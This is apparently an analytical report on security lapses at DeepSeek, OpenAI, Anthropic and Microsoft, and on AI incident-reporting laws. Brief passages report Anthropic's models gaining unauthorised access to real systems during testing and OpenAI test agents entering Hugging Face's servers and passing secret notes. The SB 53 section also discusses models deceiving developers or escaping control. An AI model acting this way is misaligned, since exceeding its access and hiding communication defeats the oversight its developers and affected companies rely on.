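DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff, and Wiz did not know whom to contact about the exposed database, so it sent the details to every email address and LinkedIn profile it could find connected to the company. Silicon UK reported that Wiz received no reply, but that the database was closed to outsiders within half an hour. Luttwak said it took less than an hour.

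DeepSeek had not explained the cause when InfoQ published *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks*. InfoQ reported that, according to the chief executive of ClickHouse, the database program refuses outside connections by default. Somebody must therefore have changed the setting, or installed the database in a way that changed it. An engineer may have wanted to reach the logs from another machine and opened them to every machine instead, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this or any other explanation.

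A user of the social network X suggested that an attacker had changed the configuration. DeepSeek was under attack that week. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that the company had paused new sign-ups after what it called a "large-scale malicious attack". But the X user mentioned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding. Flooding a database does not change its settings, so the attacker would also have had to break in, and InfoQ cited no evidence of a break-in.

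Users also had no public statement from which to learn whether DeepSeek had replaced the exposed API keys.

### What regulators did about DeepSeek

Regulators in many countries investigated DeepSeek in the following weeks, but mostly for reasons other than the open database. Italy's data protection authority sent its first questions on 28 January, the day before Wiz published. It asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Two days later it banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) found the ban still in force after a year. It grouped the concerns of regulators worldwide under five headings, none of which covers the open database: unclear privacy policies, data flows to China, the use of personal data in training, the protection of children, and the lack of a local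 representative.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which had earlier fined OpenAI over the ChatGPT incident, wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, two days after Wiz's post. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country on 15 February, after acknowledging that it had failed to take some of the commission's rules into account. The commission announced its findings on 24 April.

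The commission recorded that DeepSeek had fixed certain security vulnerabilities during the inspection. Christakis and Raj mention access controls around development environments, the systems on which engineers build and test software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes vulnerabilities that foreign media had criticised. Both descriptions would fit a widely reported database whose address began with "dev". Neither account names the database, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed.

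The commission's most forceful demands concerned DeepSeek's practice of sending the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. On security, it issued a milder "improvement recommendation", asking DeepSeek to better protect all its systems that handled personal information. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the commission issues "correction recommendations" for clear violations of the law and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is unclear but a company ought to do better.

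DeepSeek accepted the recommendations and resumed downloads on 28 April. It had 60 days to report what it had done, and the commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. So the regulator that examined DeepSeek's security most closely wanted the company to improve its protections, but did not find that they had clearly broken the law.

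Chinese regulators might have had more reason to act, since the prompts Wiz saw were in Chinese. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator did begin investigating DeepSeek in September 2026, but over Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek had been routing sensitive user data to Claude models.

### How the two exposures compare

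| | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Nearly three years | Unknown; the oldest log entry dates from about three weeks before publication |
| Existing safeguards | A scanner, which found the link | A default setting that blocks outside connections, which was not in force |
| Discoverer | Wiz, during a general scan | Wiz, within minutes of examining the company |
| Time from report to repair | Two days | Less than an hour |
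| Public explanation | A detailed post on the day Wiz published | None when the news broke |

Microsoft's exposure lasted much longer than DeepSeek's, but the difference partly reflects when someone looked for each one. Wiz examined DeepSeek at the height of its fame, and the database might otherwise have stayed open for years too. The oldest log entry is also not proof of when DeepSeek's exposure began, because the company could have opened an existing database later or deleted older entries.

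The difference in repair time is also less informative than it looks. DeepSeek only had to block outside access to a database, while Microsoft had to replace an account key, which would break every other link signed with it. Two days is quick for a large company that has to find the right team first. DeepSeek was slower in a way that the table doesn't show, because it had no obvious place to report a problem, and an outsider less patient than Wiz might have given up. Microsoft had a team to receive such reports.

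Microsoft looks better than DeepSeek on safeguards and explanation. It had built a system to catch this kind of mistake, and it told the public how that system had failed. DeepSeek may have had similar systems, but it has given outsiders no reason to think so. The most damaging fact about Microsoft's conduct came from its own disclosure, while DeepSeek's silence left critics with little to examine beyond the open database. Comparing companies by their number of known failures therefore tends to penalise the more open ones.

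Neither Microsoft nor DeepSeek noticed its own exposure in time, and the public knows about both because of Wiz, a firm that sells protection against such errors. Wiz's post on Microsoft includes instructions for finding risky tokens with its product, and both posts end by offering a demonstration. Wiz therefore has a commercial reason to dwell on worst cases, such as the files an attacker might have copied from DeepSeek's server, but this is a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts. Microsoft confirmed the link, the overly permissive token and the backups, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz sent its messages.

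Wiz's commercial interest probably had more effect on which companies it examined. Examining a famous company brings more publicity, and Wiz wrote that it had looked at DeepSeek because the company was attracting attention. Open databases are a common mistake, and nobody knows how many less famous AI companies would have failed the same test that week.

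## Why did OpenAI's 2023 break-in stay private, and would it have to be reported now?

The public learned about the exposures at Microsoft and DeepSeek because an outside firm found them. Outsiders were unlikely to discover the early 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system, and the company told its staff but not the public. The breach became public on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous sources.

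### What the intruder took

According to the Times report, as carried by The Star, the intruder copied details about the design of OpenAI's AI systems from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. So the company lost some algorithmic secrets but no model weights. According to the two people, it also lost no information about customers or partners.

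OpenAI executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also told the board, according to *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (Dey and Timsina, 2024), a Reuters summary of the New York Times story. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The Times did not report how the intruder got in, the missing fact that would reveal the most about OpenAI's operational rigor. An employee who fell for a convincing fake login page would reflect less badly on the company than an old account nobody had closed. Outsiders also don't know how long the intruder had access, how OpenAI found out, how much of the forum the intruder copied, whether any messages contained credentials, or what the company changed afterwards.

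The two sources may have known only what executives told the meeting. But the Times also printed remarks from OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, and a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, in which neither disputed the break-in. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* called the breach "relatively insignificant", assuming it was no worse than the company had told its employees. Executives had reason to be reassuring, and a few months after the break-in they may not have known its full extent. But lying would have been risky, because the engineers who had dealt with the break-in were in the room. The executives' account is probably accurate, but the damage could have been greater than they knew or disclosed.

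Even on this account, the breach shows how hard it is to match security to the value of the information being protected. OpenAI's employees discussed how its newest technology worked on a staff forum, so the forum came to hold some of the company's most valuable secrets, even though a company might reasonably give such an ordinary office tool only ordinary protection. The intruder didn't reach the models, which may have been because segmentation worked or only because the intruder never tried to get further.

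### OpenAI's reasons for silence

The two people said executives kept the breach private because the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

They may have had good grounds for that belief, such as a boast or a demand for money, which a spy would be unlikely to send, but the Times reported no such evidence. Without it, an intruder is hard to identify, because hackers can route their traffic through other people's computers and some governments use private hackers. A company can examine its own records, but it cannot force an internet provider to name a customer. The FBI can seek a court order for that, and it can compare the traces with those from other break-ins. OpenAI relied on its belief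 without consulting the FBI, the agency best placed to check it.

The belief that the intruder was a private individual, even if correct, was only partly reassuring, because such a person could still sell or publish what they had stolen. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* describes employees' worry that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too. A breach by a less capable intruder also reflects worse on OpenAI's defences.

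The other reason, that no customer had lost anything, is close to the test in privacy law. OpenAI had to report the ChatGPT bug of March 2023 to regulators because it exposed personal data. The company published a detailed account of that bug within days. Weeks later, it told only its staff about the break-in. Users had already seen the bug's effects, so OpenAI had little choice about discussing it, and its frankness then is weak evidence of how open it is when it does have a choice.

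Such a theft matters to more people than customers. If OpenAI had disclosed it, other AI companies could have checked whether they had the same weakness, and officials could have asked whether a foreign government had obtained the designs.

There were respectable arguments for not announcing the break-in. An announcement would have shown other hackers that staff forums were worth attacking. AI also seemed less dangerous then. Even in July 2024, the Times wrote that there was little evidence that AI was a significant national security risk, and cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found it not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. But these arguments mostly concern publicity. OpenAI could have told the FBI privately, and its decision not to is harder to defend.

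### Aschenbrenner's memo

The Times reported that after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

Aschenbrenner had given a fuller account a month earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed it about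 security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone from human resources also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. By his account, the company said he had leaked information, and when pressed it pointed to a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed a sensitive detail and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human brain can do, by 2027 or 2028. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a different allegation from The Information, that he had leaked information to journalists.

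Aschenbrenner said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He recalled being told that the company was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him over the memo. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment at the time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July, Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

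The two versions differ partly over what counts as a cause. OpenAI could regard the alleged leak as the reason for the dismissal and the earlier warning as only making the penalty heavier. But if someone at the company told Aschenbrenner that he would otherwise have received a warning, Bourgeois's statement was misleading. Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, written before OpenAI had replied, argued that the leaking claim was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, but stressed that this was only one side. None of these accounts quotes the memo or the written warning, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

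The "major security incident" was also probably not the break-in the Times described. Aschenbrenner was one of the first members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was announced in July 2023 and worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2025) puts his time at OpenAI at about a year, and he told Patel that he left just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after they start. This suggests that he joined in the spring of 2023 or later. The incident came a few weeks after he had written a memo as an employee, so it was probably later still. The break-in happened early in 2023, and staff heard about it that April.

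The Times nevertheless wrote that he had alluded to the break-in on the podcast. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant. One of the accounts may have a date wrong, or OpenAI may have had a second serious incident in 2023 that has stayed private. Either way, the memo is weak evidence about the break-in.

It is better evidence about OpenAI's security in general. If Aschenbrenner has the order right, he criticised the company's security before the incident, not in hindsight. He also told Patel that OpenAI called security its top priority but did not put it first when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. That directly criticises the company's operational rigor, although OpenAI had fired him. Knight told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both could be right, because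 Aschenbrenner was judging whether the company could keep out foreign spies, a much higher standard than most businesses set themselves.

### What today's rules would require

Four sets of rules that did not exist when the break-in happened now require some AI companies to report some incidents. Two are state laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The third is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, whose security chapter is *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The fourth is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

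Suppose the same break-in happened now at a company covered by all four rules, and the intruder copied design secrets from a staff forum but no weights or personal data. Each deadline in the table would apply only if the break-in met that rule's definition.

| Rule | Would the company have to report this theft? | Who receives reports | Deadline | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
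| California's SB 53 | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days | No |
| SEC rule for listed companies | Only if it is material to investors | The SEC, through a public filing | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | Yes, if the company files |

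### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.

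Design secrets could fit only under that last part, and only in an unusual case. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. A company's best methods might conceivably be worth that much. But the harm must also come from a frontier model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its controllers. An AI model that broke in on its own and stole more than $1 billion worth of secrets might meet that condition, but a person who breaks into a forum does not.

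The definition is narrow even for weights. If someone copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first part until it had caused a death or injury. The report would then come too late to prevent that harm, and the developer might never discover that a stolen copy of its model had contributed.

This narrowness was deliberate. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

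A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares companies paperwork and stops the state from keeping records of their weaknesses that hackers might steal. Fear of publicity is a weaker argument for it, because SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary that combines reports and names no company. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline and must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

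SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law does not explicitly require the framework to cover algorithmic secrets. It prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out the framework. A company could therefore stay silent about a stolen design discussion, but it could not falsely claim to be following its plan for protecting weights.

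Someone in Aschenbrenner's position might gain more from the law's protection for whistleblowers. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for warning a person with authority over them about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A memo about badly guarded weights could qualify, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer stores a model, but a memo about algorithmic secrets alone probably would not. It is unclear whether a researcher studying how to control future AI systems would count as a protected employee.

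If he did qualify, the law would shift the burden of proof to the company once he showed that his warning was probably a contributing factor in his dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and share them with officers and directors at least every quarter. A board would therefore receive security complaints routinely, without an employee having to go around the leadership.

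New York's law uses the same four-part definition, so it wouldn't cover the theft of a forum's contents either. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law is stricter than California's mainly on timing. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, compared with $1 million per violation in California. As in California, reports are exempt from disclosure. New York's first yearly summary is due in 2028. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

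### The European code

The EU code comes closer to covering a theft like OpenAI's. Companies that sign it agree to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, even if nobody has died or been injured. The code's examples include the exfiltration, or unauthorised removal, of model weights. Its glossary definition of exfiltration also includes access to a model's "associated assets". The code does not explain that phrase, which might be broad enough to cover a detailed description of a model's design.

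Two other conditions make it unlikely that the forum theft would count. The assets must come from "their secure storage", which doesn't describe a staff discussion forum well. The company's model must also have been involved in a way that directly or indirectly led to the breach, and the five days start when the company learns of that involvement. This wording fits an attack by a model better than a break-in by a person. Similarly, a passage of the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for reports when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident, and treats protection against leaks and cyberattacks as a separate duty.

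But the code's example of exfiltration includes removal by an "unauthorised actor", so its drafters evidently thought an outsider's theft of weights could count. A cautious company might report the theft of design secrets for the same reason, though one that preferred not to would have a good argument for staying silent.

Officials would learn much more from a report under the code than the public learned about the OpenAI break-in. The company would have to give the dates, the harm and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code's reporting commitment doesn't require anyone to publish these reports. Companies can also decline to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's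 enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

### The rule for listed companies

The SEC rule is the only one of the four that could make the theft public. The agency adopted it in July 2023, a few months after OpenAI told its staff about the break-in, and it applies only to publicly traded companies. OpenAI was private in 2023, so the rule would not have required it to disclose the break-in. The rule now covers Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

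A listed company has to disclose a material cybersecurity incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It has to make that decision promptly after discovering the incident. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

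The definition of an incident is broad. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules in 2026*, a guide from the compliance-software company VComply, lists unauthorised access and data theft, so copying a staff forum would qualify. Whether the incident was material is harder to judge. In American securities law, a fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important.

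Anthropic could argue either way about whether a theft like OpenAI's was material. Much of an AI company's value depends on knowing things its competitors do not, so investors might well care if somebody copied its best methods. But the company would still have those methods, its service would keep running, and no customer would have grounds to sue. Some of the secrets might also lose their value within months. Executives who thought as OpenAI's did in 2023 would probably decide that the theft was not material. They could not rely only on the absence of harm to customers, though, because materiality depends on what matters to investors.

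A company can also report an incident voluntarily, and many do. In a 2025 update, the law firm Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident on the form since April 2024. Of these, 15 used the section for material incidents and 26 used a section for other events. The count leaves out companies that decided an incident was immaterial and did not disclose it.

The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure on national security grounds, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. A company that wanted such a delay would have to involve the federal government, which OpenAI did not do in 2023.

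The SEC's four-day reporting rule may not last. Banking associations petitioned the agency to rescind it in May 2025, according to LexBlog. In January 2026 the SEC's chair invited comments on a wider overhaul of company disclosures, so that companies would no longer have to publish immaterial information (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Bankers' groups replied in a joint letter, summarised by ICBA, a trade association for community banks, that detailed disclosures can give attackers a roadmap. That is a fair objection to publishing how an intruder got in before the company has fixed the weakness, but a filing could report that design secrets were stolen without explaining how.

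## Do companies stop making the same mistakes?

Companies seldom publish everything they changed after a security lapse, but outsiders can see whether a similar one happens later. That makes recurrence a useful test of operational rigor, which includes fixing causes. Any company can leave a file in the wrong place once, but one that works out why can often make the mistake very hard to repeat. After the ChatGPT leak, the maintainers of redis-py turned a demonstration of the bug into an automatic test. Somebody at Microsoft, by contrast, renewed an expired link to a whole storage account for another thirty years.

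Whether a company has repeated a mistake depends on how broadly the mistake is defined. Nearly every exposure is a repeat if the category is "human error", and almost none is if it has to involve the same file and server. A sensible middle course is to count two lapses as the same mistake if a check the company could have added after the first would have prevented the second, since the company then had a fair chance to learn from the first.

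### Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read unpublished files from its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) traced the problem to the company's content management system, the software it used to publish web pages. The system kept all files in one store that needed no login, and it made each uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. The website did not link to the drafts, but anyone who sent the store the right request could get them.

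Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to examine the store. Many of the nearly 3,000 files he found seemed to be discarded images, banners and logos. Others were more sensitive, including the draft about the Mythos model and an image whose title described an employee's parental leave.

Anthropic secured the files after hearing from Fortune and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Human error is a fair but incomplete description, because the CMS made every upload public unless someone changed a setting. Privacy therefore depended on every employee remembering every time. With a private default, forgetting would only have left a picture missing from a web page, and somebody would soon have noticed. DeepSeek's database,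 by contrast, came with a safe default that somebody apparently overrode.

Five days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a *source map* that led to the program's entire source code. Programmers write code with descriptive names and comments, and before release a build tool usually converts it into a compact form that runs equally well but is hard for people to read. A source map links each piece of the compact code to the original, so that a developer investigating a crash can find the line responsible. Companies that want to keep their source code private leave the map out of the version they ship.

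Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public service from which programmers download software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that the source map in the npm package pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the original code in Anthropic's own cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. The code ran to about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines, and it revealed several unreleased features.

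This could happen only because the package included the map and the archive was open to the public. The open archive resembles the fault that Anthropic had just corrected on its website. In both cases, anyone who knew where to look could get private files.

The map also came from a default setting, because Bun, the software Anthropic used to build Claude Code, produces source maps unless a developer turns them off. InfoQ lists three ordinary precautions: a list of files to exclude from the package, a list of the only files to include, and a preview of the contents before publication. A list of permitted files is the safest because it also keeps out files nobody thought to exclude.

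The two leaks were five days apart, which made them look especially bad but gave Anthropic little time to learn from the first. Changing the settings of a website's file store doesn't affect how a program is packaged, and searching the whole company for anything else that was public by default would probably have taken weeks. An earlier leak of Claude Code is a much better test of whether Anthropic repeats its mistakes.

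### Had Claude Code leaked this way before?

Nolan reported a similar exposure in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and Anthropic then removed the software and took the public code down. Nolan's report does not explain how this happened. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code Source Code Leaked Through npm Registry Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes it to a source map, citing analysis by other programmers. InfoQ also wrote that versions from 2025 had reportedly contained full source maps, and that the March 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind, but did not list the other two.

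There is therefore good evidence for the 2025 exposure, and a source map very probably caused it. Anthropic had put the package on a public service, so programmers could check for a source map themselves. The count of three is less certain.

If the cause was the same, the second leak repeated the first mistake. A rule blocking any package that contained a source map would have prevented it, and Anthropic had thirteen months to add one. Anthropic may have withdrawn the faulty version in 2025 and done nothing more, or it may have added a check that disappeared when developers later changed the build process, much as a clean-up had removed a safeguard from redis-py. Losing a check is easier to forgive than never adding one, but a company that reliably does routine protective work would avoid both.

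Anthropic's comments make the first explanation, or something close to it, more likely. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested to Fortune that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them, which is more worrying. A shortcut would mostly reflect a single lapse by one employee, but if the staff followed the normal process and the source code still got out, the process had no effective check for a file that had probably caused a leak before.

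One argument for treating the leak leniently is that anyone who installed Claude Code already had the compact version of the code. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that this version was enough for people who really wanted the code. Anthropic might have decided that the source wasn't worth much effort to protect. Another commenter pointed out that attackers can get around a program's defences more easily if they know where those defences are, so the original code was still useful to them.

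Older companies make this mistake too. Apple released a redesigned App Store website in late 2025 with debugging files left active, which let anyone with a browser read its internal code, according to Nolan. A single leak of this type is therefore poor evidence of unusual carelessness, though a second is harder to excuse. Apple had also leaked information through its website in 2018, but through a public file that listed the names of upcoming iPhones. A check for debugging files would not have caught that leak.

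### What "not a security breach" settles

Anthropic described the Claude Code leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". This is correct, because Anthropic published the code itself, so there was no intruder who might still be inside its systems. Anthropic also said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, so customers had no passwords to change.

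The phrase does not settle whether Anthropic was careless or how much harm the leak did. An exposure can reflect worse on a company than a break-in does, and a competitor can learn as much from code published by accident as from stolen code.

Anthropic also said it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat, but when InfoQ wrote about the leak, the company had given no details beyond withdrawing the affected versions. OpenAI was more specific after the ChatGPT bug. It described a new check on who owned each record, so outsiders could judge whether that would work.

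### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Anthropic suffered an actual breach, carried out by security researchers. Cathedral, a start-up founded a few months earlier by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) against Anthropic's systems. It was working under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT.

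The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. The affected systems also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code of its AI systems or any model weights. The value of the Slack messages is the hardest to judge, because neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has disclosed how technical they were. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI had already shown that staff discussions can contain design secrets.

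An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That compares well with Microsoft's dismissed scanner warning. But "some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed. The agents needed less than twelve hours to get in, so even a same-day response could have come after they had seen most of what they wanted.

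Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business tools. If so, the twelve-hour figure leaves out those failed attempts, and Anthropic had protected its own software better than the tools it bought, as the stakes view predicts. But Anthropic is the only source for this, and a few days of attempts by one small company is a modest test.

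The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice among security researchers. That does not really answer the accusation, since researchers can look at very little data and still leave steps out of their report. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the dispute, because Cathedral's report was still a draft and nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws.

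Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the size of the risk. Cathedral presented its results as a warning that ordinary office software could undermine the protection of America's most sensitive technology. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

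Everyone in this argument had something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was a few weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered connecting outside applications to a company's systems risky for everybody, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

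Anthropic already had reason to look at its suppliers. The content system that exposed the Mythos draft was an outside product. In April 2026 outsiders managed to use Mythos itself, which a specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called a supply chain problem. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company then promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on", according to Capacity's *how anthropic ai was able to hack three companies*, but Cathedral got in less than three months later.

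The source map exposures are probably repeats of one mistake, but these three incidents had different causes. No single check would have caught a file store with a bad default, a misunderstanding about a test and a flaw in a human resources tool. In all three, though, Anthropic did not know well enough what its suppliers had left open. The October breach is better evidence of unfinished work than of an empty promise, because three months is a short time for a large company to examine every supplier.

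### OpenAI after 2023

None of OpenAI's best-known later lapses involved the cache that had mixed up users' data in March 2023. In July 2024 a developer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, showed that the ChatGPT Mac app stored conversations as plain text in a place where other programs could read them. An attacker would have needed software already running on the victim's computer, so this was less serious than an open database. OpenAI released an update that encrypted the conversations. A review before release should have caught the problem, because where an app stores private chats is one of the more obvious things to check.

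In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The intruder copied names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details. The break-in happened on Mixpanel's systems, though OpenAI had chosen to send Mixpanel data that identified users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers.

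Eight months later, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into OpenAI through another supplier's product, the Discourse software that ran OpenAI's public help forum. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the forum contained an outdated component with a flaw that the component's developers had fixed about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-on system, let the researchers take over employees' accounts. Deutscher dates these events to June, while the researchers' own account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), dates them to 25 July.

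One of those accounts could reach the private repository that holds OpenAI's core source code. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers proved this by proposing a harmless change, then stopped without examining the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. The breach still went further than Cathedral's apparently did, since Anthropic says its own source code stayed out of reach. Better supplier checks might have caught the old component, but Discourse isn't solely to blame, because only OpenAI could have corrected its sign-on system.

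Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). The trouble had begun inside OpenAI's tests about two months earlier, and OpenAI apparently learned of the entry only when Hugging Face disclosed it a week later.

### Which causes keep coming back

Most of these lapses have one of four causes, and some have two. The first is an unsafe default, a setting that exposes data unless somebody changes it. The second is a missing release check, which lets a faulty product reach the public. The third is a problem that starts with a supplier's product or staff. The fourth is a warning that the company missed or didn't follow up fully.

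| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default | Website files public unless marked private; source maps produced unless turned off | None among these cases | Grok Build |
| Missing release check | Source code of Claude Code, in 2025 and 2026 | Unencrypted chats in the Mac app | Apple's debugging files |
| Supplier | Content system; testing partner; business software | Mixpanel; forum software | None among these cases |
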